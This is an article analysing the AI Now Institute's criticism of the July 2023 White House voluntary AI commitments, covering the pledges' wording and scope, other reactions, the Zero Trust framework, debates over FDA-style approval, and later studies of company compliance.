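# AI Now Institute's criticism of the July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

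## The July 2023 pledges and AI Now's response

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on how they would develop artificial intelligence. The commitments covered testing, security, public reporting and research, and no law required the companies to keep them. Critics responded within days, including the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York. It objected that the White House had settled the matter privately with the companies, that the list left out the subjects likely to cost them most, and that the country needed accountability rather than more research.

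The AI Now Institute studies the social consequences of AI and the power of the firms that build it. By its own account, it began in 2017, has been independent since mid-2022, and takes no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. Foundations fund its work. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a critical profile that takes its list of funders from AI Now's website, names five supporters as of June 2024: Luminate and the Omidyar Network, both set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and the Ford, Mozilla and Open Society foundations. Earlier funders included Microsoft Research and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Microsoft and Google both signed the 2023 commitments, but AI Now had stopped accepting corporate money by then.

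Amba Kak, then AI Now's executive director, spoke for the institute on the pledges. She had worked in the Biden administration until 2022 as senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, according to AI Now Institute's *Amba Kak*. In April 2023, AI Now had published a report that described the concentration of economic and political power in large technology companies as one of the hardest problems of the time and called on those companies to show that they were doing no harm. Her reaction in July follows from that position, and someone worried mainly about AI-assisted bioweapons would have read the pledges quite differently.

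### The eight pledges

The White House published the full text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, under three headings. In short form, the companies promised to:

Safety

1. Test models by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm), with their own staff and with outsiders.
2. Share information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

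Security

3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.

Trust

5. Develop watermarks or similar mechanisms so that people can recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on what their systems can do, where they fail, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
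8. Build advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

The pledges that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time. The companies intended all the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

### Kak's comment

AI Now's response consists of a few sentences that Kak gave to the Guardian and that the AI Now Institute reproduced on its website. No fuller statement from that week appears to exist, so AI Now's position at the time has to be read off little more than a hundred words. They contain four objections:

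1. Closed process. "A closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" was not enough, and Kak wanted a "much more wide-ranging public deliberation".
2. Missing subjects. The list covered problems "comfortable to business as usual". She named "competition concerns" and "discriminatory impacts" as things that it left out.
3. Research in place of accountability. The companies had offered to research privacy and bias, but "we already have robust bodies of research on both".
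4. Business models. A public debate would raise issues that companies "almost certainly won't voluntarily commit to", because the results might "more directly impact their business models".

Kak argued that the closed process led to weak commitments, and that a wider debate would have produced a substantively different list.

She asked for "accountability" but did not define it. Three weeks later, AI Now and two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), published the Zero Trust framework, a proposal that set out a detailed demand for enforceable rules. She did not reject voluntary promises outright. At a later international summit, where she was one of three civil society representatives, she praised companies' commitments to test models before deployment but warned that a few private actors might entrench their dominance, according to AI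 Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*.

### Who negotiated the pledges

White House officials and the companies worked out the pledges over several months. According to the official fact sheet, which the policy database AGORA archived as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and the White House then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden Push* (2023) reports that White House aides attributed the deal to months of intensive behind-the-scenes lobbying. The aides probably meant that the White House lobbied the companies, though the phrase leaves this open.

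Most accounts describe the government as leading the process. OpenAI, in *Moving AI governance forward*, called it "coordinated by the White House". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called it "White House-led" in a statement to FedScoop for *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, officials formulated the terms in consultation with technology leaders. The companies had some reason to describe the process this way, since a promise to a president looks weightier than one they came up with themselves. None of these accounts identifies who proposed or removed which clause.

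There is also evidence that the companies influenced the content. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that the vagueness of the pledges could reflect what the companies were willing to accept. A New York Times report, republished in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, described the rules as "largely the lowest common denominator" and cited experts who thought that the companies were already following them. Even if the government wrote the text, it could have been limited to terms that all seven companies would accept.

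The evidence indicates that each company held a veto. One could paraphrase Kak's argument as a complaint that the pledges let industry set its own terms, but that wording is not hers and goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

Officials met groups from outside government and industry in the weeks before Biden announced the pledges on 21 July. On 30 June they held a listening session with union leaders, which the White House (2023) summarised as a discussion of AI's effects on jobs, health, privacy and civil rights. On 12 July Harris met ten consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, including the heads of the AFL-CIO (a federation of US unions), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and AARP, which represents older Americans. They discussed scams aimed at the elderly, a biased algorithm that kept women from getting job interviews, and automated trackers that made warehouse workers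 skip breaks. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) does not list AI Now among the participants or mention company pledges.

Remarks to Harris by one participant, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, point the same way (CDT, 2023). She asked for rules on how federal agencies buy and use AI, directives against discrimination in federally funded programmes, and stronger enforcement by agencies. She also warned that excitement over generative AI, and over the long-term risks of very capable models, might distract from harms already under way. She did not mention any pledges, as she probably would have if the White House had circulated a draft for comment, though officials may have consulted individual groups in private.

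The White House made much the same distinction in its own fact sheet. It named 20 governments, including those of Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the UK, with which it had "already consulted on the voluntary commitments". It wrote only that participants in Harris's meeting had discussed risks related to AI. On the published record, foreign governments had a chance to comment on the pledges, but American unions and civil rights groups did not. The White House did not say in the fact sheet what the 20 governments asked for or whether the text changed as a result.

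So Kak was right about the procedure, but some private bargaining is unavoidable because a voluntary agreement needs the consent of whoever signs it. The White House also published the finished text in full. In 2026, by contrast, the Trump administration drew up a voluntary review process for new models that only the participating companies may read, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Still, the Biden White House could have published a draft first, or asked Harris's ten guests for comments on one.

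### Other reactions that July

Many other groups also wanted more than voluntary pledges, though most were politer about the White House. EPIC (2023) appreciated the administration's effort and asked Congress and federal regulators for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails". James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, commended Biden's leadership in its *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), but added that, judging by their record, many technology companies do not "walk the walk" on such promises. He wanted legislation and agency rules quickly. Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023) opens by applauding the administration. Within a month EPIC and Accountable Tech were AI Now's co-authors, so their politer tone probably doesn't reflect different aims.

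Several people shared Kak's unease about who had taken part in the discussions. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that corporate leaders belonged in the conversation but "should not be leading" it. In the same report, Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), the political economist Victor Menaldo made an argument about competition that was close to Kak's. He warned that established firms could game such agreements while newcomers had no say.

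Morar and Trivedi (2023), analysts at New America's Open Technology Institute, continued the criticism after the signing in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*. They pointed out that the text lets companies develop shared safety standards and consult civil society only at their own discretion. They also found no timelines or means of enforcement. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) similarly notes the lack of benchmarks for judging whether a company has kept its word. Morar and Trivedi proposed adding interim reports, independent audits and agreed consequences for failure to the voluntary scheme, and passing legislation as well. Kak's comment proposes no such changes to the voluntary scheme.

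By contrast, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the pledges as soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct without binding legal force. They argued that AI was changing fast and that policymakers can create and refine soft law much faster than statutes. They also urged the administration to steer the European Union away from "heavy-handed regulations" such as its proposed AI Act. They had a point about speed. The White House secured the pledges less than three months after the May meeting, while one of its officials told Bloomberg that European rules might need at least two years to affect AI firms. But speed doesn't help with the subjects Kak cared about, which were the ones the companies would keep off the list.

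Brandie Nonnecke, director of a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, took a more interesting route. On 25 July Tech Brew quoted her as a sceptic: the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". (White House chief of staff Jeff Zients had told Bloomberg that companies "can't grade their own homework", yet the pledges do not require any particular outside expert to approve a release.) Six days later Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, argued that, given a divided Congress, the pledges might be the strongest steps available in the United States. She gave these reasons:

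- The FTC can act against deceptive and unfair practices, and the testing and reporting that the companies promised would generate documents for it to use as evidence.
- Voluntary disclosure avoids a constitutional fight. In *Washington Post v. McManus* a court struck down a Maryland law that compelled online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, on the ground that it compelled speech. A law forcing AI companies to open up their data and models could meet the same fate.
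- Secretive competitors would start to share information about common risks. Four of the seven had already founded an industry association for AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum.

Nonnecke's case for transparency rests partly on a generous reading of the commitments. She wrote that the companies had committed to tools giving auditors and researchers access to data and models, but the text contains no such promise. The companies promised to reward people who report flaws, to use outside experts in red-teaming, and to build tools for checking whether their system had produced a given piece of content. The FTC argument is a more serious challenge to Kak because it offers a way to give voluntary promises legal consequences. However, it depended on the FTC choosing to act, and nobody could know in July 2023 whether it would. Nonnecke also conceded that the companies had financial incentives to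 write flattering reports.

The White House did not claim that the pledges were sufficient either. In their text, it called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Biden told the executives that the technology would require "some new laws, regulations and oversight", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). Zients promised NPR that the administration would use every federal lever to enforce the commitments, and said that legislation was also necessary. Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, went furthest. She made a point similar to Kak's objection about business models, telling the Associated Press in August that market realities are "a constraint on how far these individual companies can go", as carried in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*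 (2023).

The two sides therefore agreed that binding rules should follow. They disagreed about whether a privately negotiated list was a good way to begin, which depends largely on whether it would speed up legislation or delay it. Reporters covering the announcement were split on that question. Axios warned that the pledges could become a rationale to "slow-walk" tougher bills, although a White House official insisted that they did not remove the need for legislation. The Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser said the companies were trying to forestall or shape regulation, but judged that the pledges were unlikely to slow it.

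One signatory, Microsoft, asked for more regulation when its president, Brad Smith, backed a licensing regime for highly capable models. This is a weak counterexample to Kak's claim that companies will not volunteer for what threatens their business. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported a worry among experts and smaller competitors that rules of this kind would favour rich first movers, including Microsoft, by pricing others out. A company offering to accept limits on its own market power would be a stronger counterexample, but none of the seven seems to have done that in July 2023.

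## What the wording of the pledges shows

Kak named competition and discrimination as subjects that were "not on the list". She was right about competition, as the text contains nothing about market power, mergers or access to computing. Pledge 2 comes closest, but it has rival companies cooperate by setting up or joining a forum to develop shared safety standards. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought that the White House's endorsement might ease worries about antitrust law limiting such cooperation. This could be good for safety, but someone worried about market concentration would be unlikely to ask for it.

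On discrimination she overstated her case, as a reading of the White House text shows:

| Subject | Testing (pledge 1) | Public reports (pledge 6) | Research (pledge 7) | Specific duty to prevent or remedy harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | No | No | Yes | No |
| Competition | No | No | No | No |

The companies promised to give "significant attention" in red-teaming to bias and discrimination, along with weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication. Their public reports must also discuss each new model's effects on fairness and bias.

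However, the pledges don't oblige a company to act on what it finds. Ee and O'Brien noted that they do not explain how red-teaming results will affect decisions about release. A company could discover that its model ranks women's job applications below men's, publish the finding, release the model anyway, and still keep pledges 1 and 6. The introduction mentions a duty to ensure that AI "does not promote bias and discrimination", but the numbered pledges don't require this. The closest they come is a promise in pledge 7 to work "generally" on managing the risks of AI, and it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking it.

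Kak's complaint about research applies better to privacy. The companies promised to research privacy protection and, in general terms, to advance privacy. They also agreed that watermarks need not identify users, which allows companies to leave out identifying information but doesn't require them to. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*, a post by the law firm Kelley Drye, points out that the pledges don't seem to cover the data used to train models, the source of many privacy disputes.

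### The scope clause

Pledges 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 apply only to models or systems "in scope". The scope clause defines these as generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the models a new one would have to surpass. These pledges therefore covered only the next generation of models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* explains.

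This makes Kak's comment more plausible. Pledge 7 does not mention particular models, so it applied immediately, while the promises to test for bias and report on it did not. For systems already in use, the companies had offered little besides research.

A frontier limit makes sense for bioweapons or cyberattacks, where people worry about abilities that no released model has yet, but much less for discrimination, because an old or weak model can screen job applications just as unfairly as a new one. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues similarly that the risks depend closely on where and how people use a system. It also mistakenly attributes to the pledges a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which comes from Biden's later executive order on AI. The pledges contain no number, and no method for deciding which of two models is "overall more powerful". The same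 disagreement came back in 2026, when the Trump administration announced plans to test frontier models before release. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) objected to relying on a single laboratory check of models labeled "frontier".

Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could also have signed and then never released a model in scope. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and the new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, closed this gap by comparing each new model with the same company's most advanced one. A smaller developer's next flagship would be covered even if GPT-4 outperformed it. Existing models and new models weaker than the company's best stayed out of scope.

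Other changes in September loosened the terms. Companies had to red-team for the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their testing and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy law and their contracts. A new sentence said that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in developing AI. Some of this is reasonable, since a firm that makes image-editing software probably doesn't need to test whether it can help someone make nerve agents. But the company decides which risks are relevant, and the list includes bias as well as weapons, so a company could also decide that it doesn't need to test for bias.

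### Expiry, deadlines and penalties

Under the expiry clause, the pledges last until regulations on the same issues come into force. This has an advantage over a fixed end date, because the pledges don't lapse if Congress does nothing. But the companies only "intend" them to last that long, so a company could still withdraw early. The clause also leaves open whether a European or Californian law would count, and whether the regulations have to be as demanding as the pledges they replace.

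The White House wrote that the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but Morar and Trivedi noticed that the text has no timelines. Pledge 5, for example, requires watermarks or similar marks only on content from systems that a company introduces after it has developed the marking technology, so a company that is slow to develop it can release unmarked systems in the meantime.

No outside body monitors compliance, and the pledges include no penalties for breaking them. The companies write their own reports and are allowed to leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

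### Could the FTC enforce the pledges?

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on deceptive practices behind Nonnecke's argument, might supply some of what is missing. Kelley Drye's post, published four days after the announcement, treats the pledges themselves as enforceable promises:

- Senior people from all seven companies affirmed the pledges in public, and several companies repeated them on their own websites.
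- The FTC had brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as Privacy Shield, a programme for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States.
- The FTC judges a claim by the "net impression" it leaves on a reasonable consumer, so vague drafting protects a company less than it would in a contract dispute.
- The states have almost identical powers.

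The post singles out the promises to test models and to report their capabilities and limitations as specific enough to act on. It concedes that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave leeway, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have seldom ruled on the theory.

Liability for deception also ordinarily requires a *material* statement or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, as the International Center for Law & Economics stressed in its comments on a 2026 FTC proposal about AI outputs. Few people probably choose a chatbot because of what its maker promised the president. A business that buys access to a model after reading about its safety testing would have a more convincing claim.

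The FTC's authority over deceptive practices has survived the change of administration. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* reports that the FTC stated in the proposal that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. Holland & Knight (2026) describe federal policy as limiting enforcement theories that may impede innovation while keeping the FTC's authority over deceptive practices.

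Calling the pledges unenforceable is too strong, because the FTC could treat a broken pledge as deception. But deception law holds companies only to what they said, so it doesn't cover subjects the pledges left out. A company that promised to research bias and did so has deceived nobody, even if its products are biased.

### The Zero Trust framework

AI Now and its two co-authors published the framework on 10 August 2023, the day before the hacker convention DEF CON was due to host a public red-teaming event. AI companies had agreed to take part in the event at the White House's urging. In the press release from Accountable Tech (2023), AI Now's managing director, Sarah Myers West, said that "voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable regulation".

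Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) starts with laws already in force. It calls on agencies to apply civil rights, housing, credit and disability law to automated discrimination, and competition law to practices such as tying one product to another. It singles out for praise the FTC's remedy of making companies delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. None of these measures required action by Congress, and four federal agencies had already promised in April 2023 to use their powers over automated systems, according to CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework*.

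Next come bright-line rules, meaning rules that plainly forbid or require something and leave little to judgement. The groups distrusted complex schemes built on audits, especially audits by the company itself or its contractors, which they thought favoured large firms and overburdened small ones. They proposed to ban:

- emotion recognition
- predictive policing
- remote biometric identification, including facial recognition in public places
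- social scoring
- fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers

The groups' proposal would have let companies collect sensitive information only when it was strictly necessary for a service the person had requested. It would also have banned surveillance advertising, most secondary uses of personal data, and the use of biometric data in schools, workplaces, housing and hiring.

Their most radical proposal, on competition, would have barred dominant cloud providers from owning, or having a beneficial interest in, large-scale commercial AI. The groups named Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which they said had captured a $500 billion market, and cited earlier separations in railways, banking and telecommunications. Taken literally, the rule would probably have forced Google to split its models from its cloud business and Microsoft to give up its interest in OpenAI. All three companies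 had signed the pledges three weeks earlier, but they seem very unlikely to have accepted this rule voluntarily.

The remaining principle puts the burden of proof on companies. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to document reasonably foreseeable harms and its plans to reduce them, and show that the system works as advertised. Regulators could demand more tests or changes before approving it, and a public version of the documents would go into a federal database. After release, the company would face yearly civil rights and privacy assessments, with independent auditors given full access to its data.

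The groups compared this with drug approval. A drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to begin human trials, runs three phases of trials, and then applies to sell the drug. About one in ten drugs that enter trials gets approval, and monitoring continues afterwards. The groups added that this was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'", and that AI governance had to be faster and more flexible. EPIC's Ben Winters also told CyberScoop that they were not endorsing a new regulator. Somebody would still have to review the evidence before release, but the framework does not specify which agency.

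### Objections to approval before release

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued against licensing in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing*, two months before the framework appeared. They argued that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many formal assessments would be obsolete before they were finished. They also warned that developers might move abroad, and that established companies would help write the rules and, as critics of Microsoft's licensing proposal also feared, gain from them. They thought existing agencies already had most of the relevant expertise.

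People who share AI Now's concern about concentration have also raised the worry about incumbents. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warned that requiring licences to build advanced models would leave only a handful of companies able to build them. They were criticising a narrower proposal than the Zero Trust framework, but any costly approval process could have the same effect.

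Such objections were still current in 2026. In July, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, ruled out an "FDA for AI" and said that needing a team of lawyers to release a model would put "sand in the gears", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that FDA-style approval causes delays, and gives the heart drug propranolol as an example. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The Cato Institute (2026) feared that an AI regulator would punish companies that the government disliked. In October, however, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval process, according to Shibu's *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

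AI Now gives its fullest answers in its 2024 report on the FDA, which grew out of a workshop with experts on medicine, law and computing. On cost and delay, AI Now points to the FDA's use of "end points", measures of success that the agency and the manufacturer agree on for each product. An AI regulator could likewise adjust its demands to each use. AI Now also argues that requiring approval before sale gives companies a reason to produce information about their products that they otherwise would not. It considers red-teaming less effective at this because companies choose the tests and look only for risks, not for evidence that the product works.

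The report concedes that regulation can protect incumbents, calling the FDA "a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition between firms". It also cites an estimate that fees from the companies under review pay for 65% of the agency's work, and suggests designing any new regulator on the assumption that industry will try to influence it. The bright-line rules in the Zero Trust framework partly address the competition problem, since a small firm can obey a ban without hiring many lawyers, but they don't help with the cost of proving that a permitted product is safe.

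The report also narrows the drug comparison. Many participants answered "No, at least not in that exact form" when asked whether the United States needs an FDA for AI. FDA-style review works best for a specific application, whose safety and benefits a regulator can test. Nobody can list all the possible uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so the report recommends documentation at a minimum and looks to financial regulation for other ideas. This limit is significant because the July pledges were mainly about general-purpose models.

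### An unfair hiring tool under both regimes

Suppose that in August 2023 a small software firm builds a tool on GPT-4 to screen job applications. An employer buys it, and the tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men.

Neither the software firm nor the employer signed the pledges, so they have promised nothing under them. OpenAI did sign, but the pledges don't cover GPT-4, so they don't require OpenAI to test it for bias or report on its effects. Only the promise to prioritise research still applies. If the firm had used a later model that the pledges covered, OpenAI would have had to red-team it for bias and publish its limitations, perhaps including a warning against use in hiring. It would not have had to check what the firm then did with the model. A rejected applicant could still sue the employer under anti-discrimination law, but that right existed before the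 pledges.

Under the Zero Trust framework, the outcome depends first on whether a person makes the decision. If the tool rejects applicants on its own, the ban on fully automated hiring applies and nobody has to prove bias. If a recruiter approves each rejection, the tool may be legal, even if the recruiter approves hundreds in an hour without reading them. The framework doesn't distinguish between real review and this kind of approval, so the rule is less clear than it looks.

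A tool not covered by the ban would need evidence before release. The groups cited job applicant screening as an example of a system that requires its own kind of testing. The software firm would have to document the risk of discrimination and show how it had addressed it, while OpenAI would have duties suited to its role as supplier of the model. Yearly audits might catch bias that the first tests missed. The complaint procedure is weaker, because the framework offers it to "users", and in this case the user is arguably the employer. AI Now's 2024 report makes this distinction between the buyers of AI systems and the people they use them on.

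Proving fairness would also be difficult. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that putting a principle like fairness into practice is not self-evident or value-neutral, and sometimes not technically feasible. If 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants meet a job's requirements, a tool that selects exactly those 80 people passes one common fairness test, because it treats all qualified applicants alike, but fails another, because it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. A regulator could choose a measure in advance, as the FDA does with end points, but the framework does not propose one.

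Approval could even make a hiring tool's mistakes more widespread. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that if many employers use the same AI tool, they may all reject a candidate whom it misjudges. If the cost of approval left only two or three hiring tools on the market, applicants would find it harder to escape a bias that the regulator had missed.

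## What studies of the companies found

In July 2024, a year after the announcement, journalists made the first checks on whether the companies had kept the pledges. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven signatories what they had done about each pledge, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Heikkilä found that the companies had made progress on red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research. She found less evidence that they shared information, encouraged outsiders to report flaws, or reported publicly on their systems. Merve Hickok, who teaches at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that she saw "some good practices towards their own products" but thought the companies were nowhere near good governance or "protection of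 rights at large", according to the University of Michigan School of Information.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same month, is harsher. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies technically met most pledges, but often weakly:

- OpenAI's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded problems with its models.
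- The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards.
- Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk that pledge 1 names. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor.

Stein-Perlman added that pledge 4 was so vague that even a bounty with large exclusions arguably complied. Grant Fergusson of EPIC complained that outsiders didn't know exactly what the companies tested for or what they found.

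### Scores for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive assessment. They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the pledges' wording and applied them to the seven original signatories and the nine companies that signed later, which gave 480 scores. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described; press reports, leaks and outside tests didn't count.

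Two of the four authors scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four then settled the rest together. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the pledges. Scoring by coin toss would produce agreement about half the time, so small differences between companies, such as OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic, probably mean little.

The companies' average score was 53%, though the abstract in the published conference proceedings gives 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta, both at 67%. Inflection scored 37%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven July signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

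The scores also varied a lot by pledge. The right-hand column below averages the paper's scores for the July signatories:

| Pledge | All 16 companies | Seven July signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | 57% |
| 2. Information sharing | 53% | 75% |
| 3. Security of model weights | 17% | 38% |
| 4. Flaws reported by outsiders | 34% | 71% |
| 5. Watermarking | 92% | 100% |
| 6. Public reporting | 64% | 76% |
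| 7. Research on societal risks | 55% | 71% |
| 8. Help with society's challenges | 35% | 43% |

The paper gives two different averages for model weight security, 17% and 22.9%. The discrepancy apparently comes from the score for Palantir, a data analytics company, which the text lists among eleven companies that scored zero but a chart shows with full marks. The table here uses 17%, which fits the paper's statement that no company got full marks on this pledge.

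The watermarking score is inflated. Half of the companies, including Anthropic and Inflection, made no models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks by default. Still, the other eight companies averaged 84%, which would be the best result for any pledge, so the progress that Heikkilä found on watermarking seems real.

The score for weight security is probably too low, because the method counts undisclosed practices as unmet, and companies have good reasons not to publish how they protect their weights. Inflection, for example, scored zero, but in January 2025 it told the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, that it encrypted its weights and let only vetted staff handle them. The centre published this reply, but the claim rests on the company's word alone. Wang and colleagues pointed out, however, that some openness is possible,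 because each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed that it ran a programme against insider threats.

Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the 34% score on pledge 4, where eight companies scored zero, because a bounty that nobody knows about won't attract many reports. Even the scores above zero may be too high. Google and Meta got credit for covering AI systems in their bounties, though Transformer had reported five months earlier that the bounties excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI got full marks, either because it had improved its scheme or because the scorers were more lenient than Stein-Perlman.

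### Discrimination and privacy in the scores

The study is less informative for anyone who shares Kak's concerns, because none of its indicators measures whether discrimination or harm to privacy fell. Wang and colleagues scored what companies had documented, and a company with extensive documentation can still have products that treat people unfairly.

Two indicators cover bias along with other risks. One is whether a company's red-teaming covered every risk listed in pledge 1, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. The other is whether a company reported on its model's societal risks, such as effects on fairness. Inflection, Meta and Microsoft did not earn that point, although pledge 6 requires such reporting for models in scope.

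Pledge 7 names bias, but none of its four indicators covers research on it. They cover trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy, and the protection of children. Adobe earned no credit for its fairness research because the scorers did not count it as safety research. Amazon earned the privacy point by publishing research on subjects such as generating text privately. Kak considered this sort of contribution inadequate, and it reveals little about how Amazon treats people's data.

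The researchers acknowledged how leniently they had to score the companies. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers questioned whether such vague commitments mean anything.

The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledges. Wang and colleagues suspected that the July signatories did better because their business practices already fitted the commitments, which is close to Kak's view that the list was comfortable for business as usual. There is some evidence that the pledges made companies more open. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that Google in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024 published updates on their progress, which they would have had less reason to do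 if they had made no pledges.

### After the Biden administration

After Donald Trump's election in November 2024, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they still felt bound by the commitments. Among the July signatories, only Inflection plainly said that its commitments remained. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration, and Amazon promised "continued collaboration" with policymakers, but neither said whether it still felt bound. Two later signatories, Nvidia and Scale AI, said they stood by the pledges.

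The replies to the Brennan Center two months later were more informative. Schrantz wrote that Amazon continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments", and described red-teaming and invisible watermarks in its image and video models. Google addressed each of the eight pledges. Microsoft was asked about both the pledges and a separate accord on elections, but sent material only about the accord. Inflection admitted that it had no formal watermarking system and was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models. It had promised outside red-teaming eighteen months earlier, though it may not have broken that promise because of the scope clause.

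Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic's web page for listing every commitment and matching each one to the company's actions. In early 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the July 2023 commitments had disappeared from the page. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that this was not "a change in substance" and that the company still followed the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic also told TechCrunch that it would add a section showing where its progress matched the commitments, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, a rewrite of TechCrunch's report.

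The page, which Anthropic updated in July 2026, describes much of what the pledges asked for, including outside testing, bug bounties and public reports on each new family of models. But its labels link these practices to later agreements, such as a G7 code of conduct and the promises companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. This suggests that the 2023 pledges no longer matter much as a separate set of promises, though it doesn't mean Anthropic has abandoned them. None of the seven companies seems to have publicly reaffirmed the pledges by name in 2026.

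### Conduct in 2025 and 2026

Later assessments did not score the eight pledges again, but they cover some of the same topics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates how much developers disclose about their models, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The index does not rate the same companies every year, so the averages are hard to compare. The ranking of the six companies rated in all three editions is a better comparison, and in it Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025. Meta's score halved in a year.

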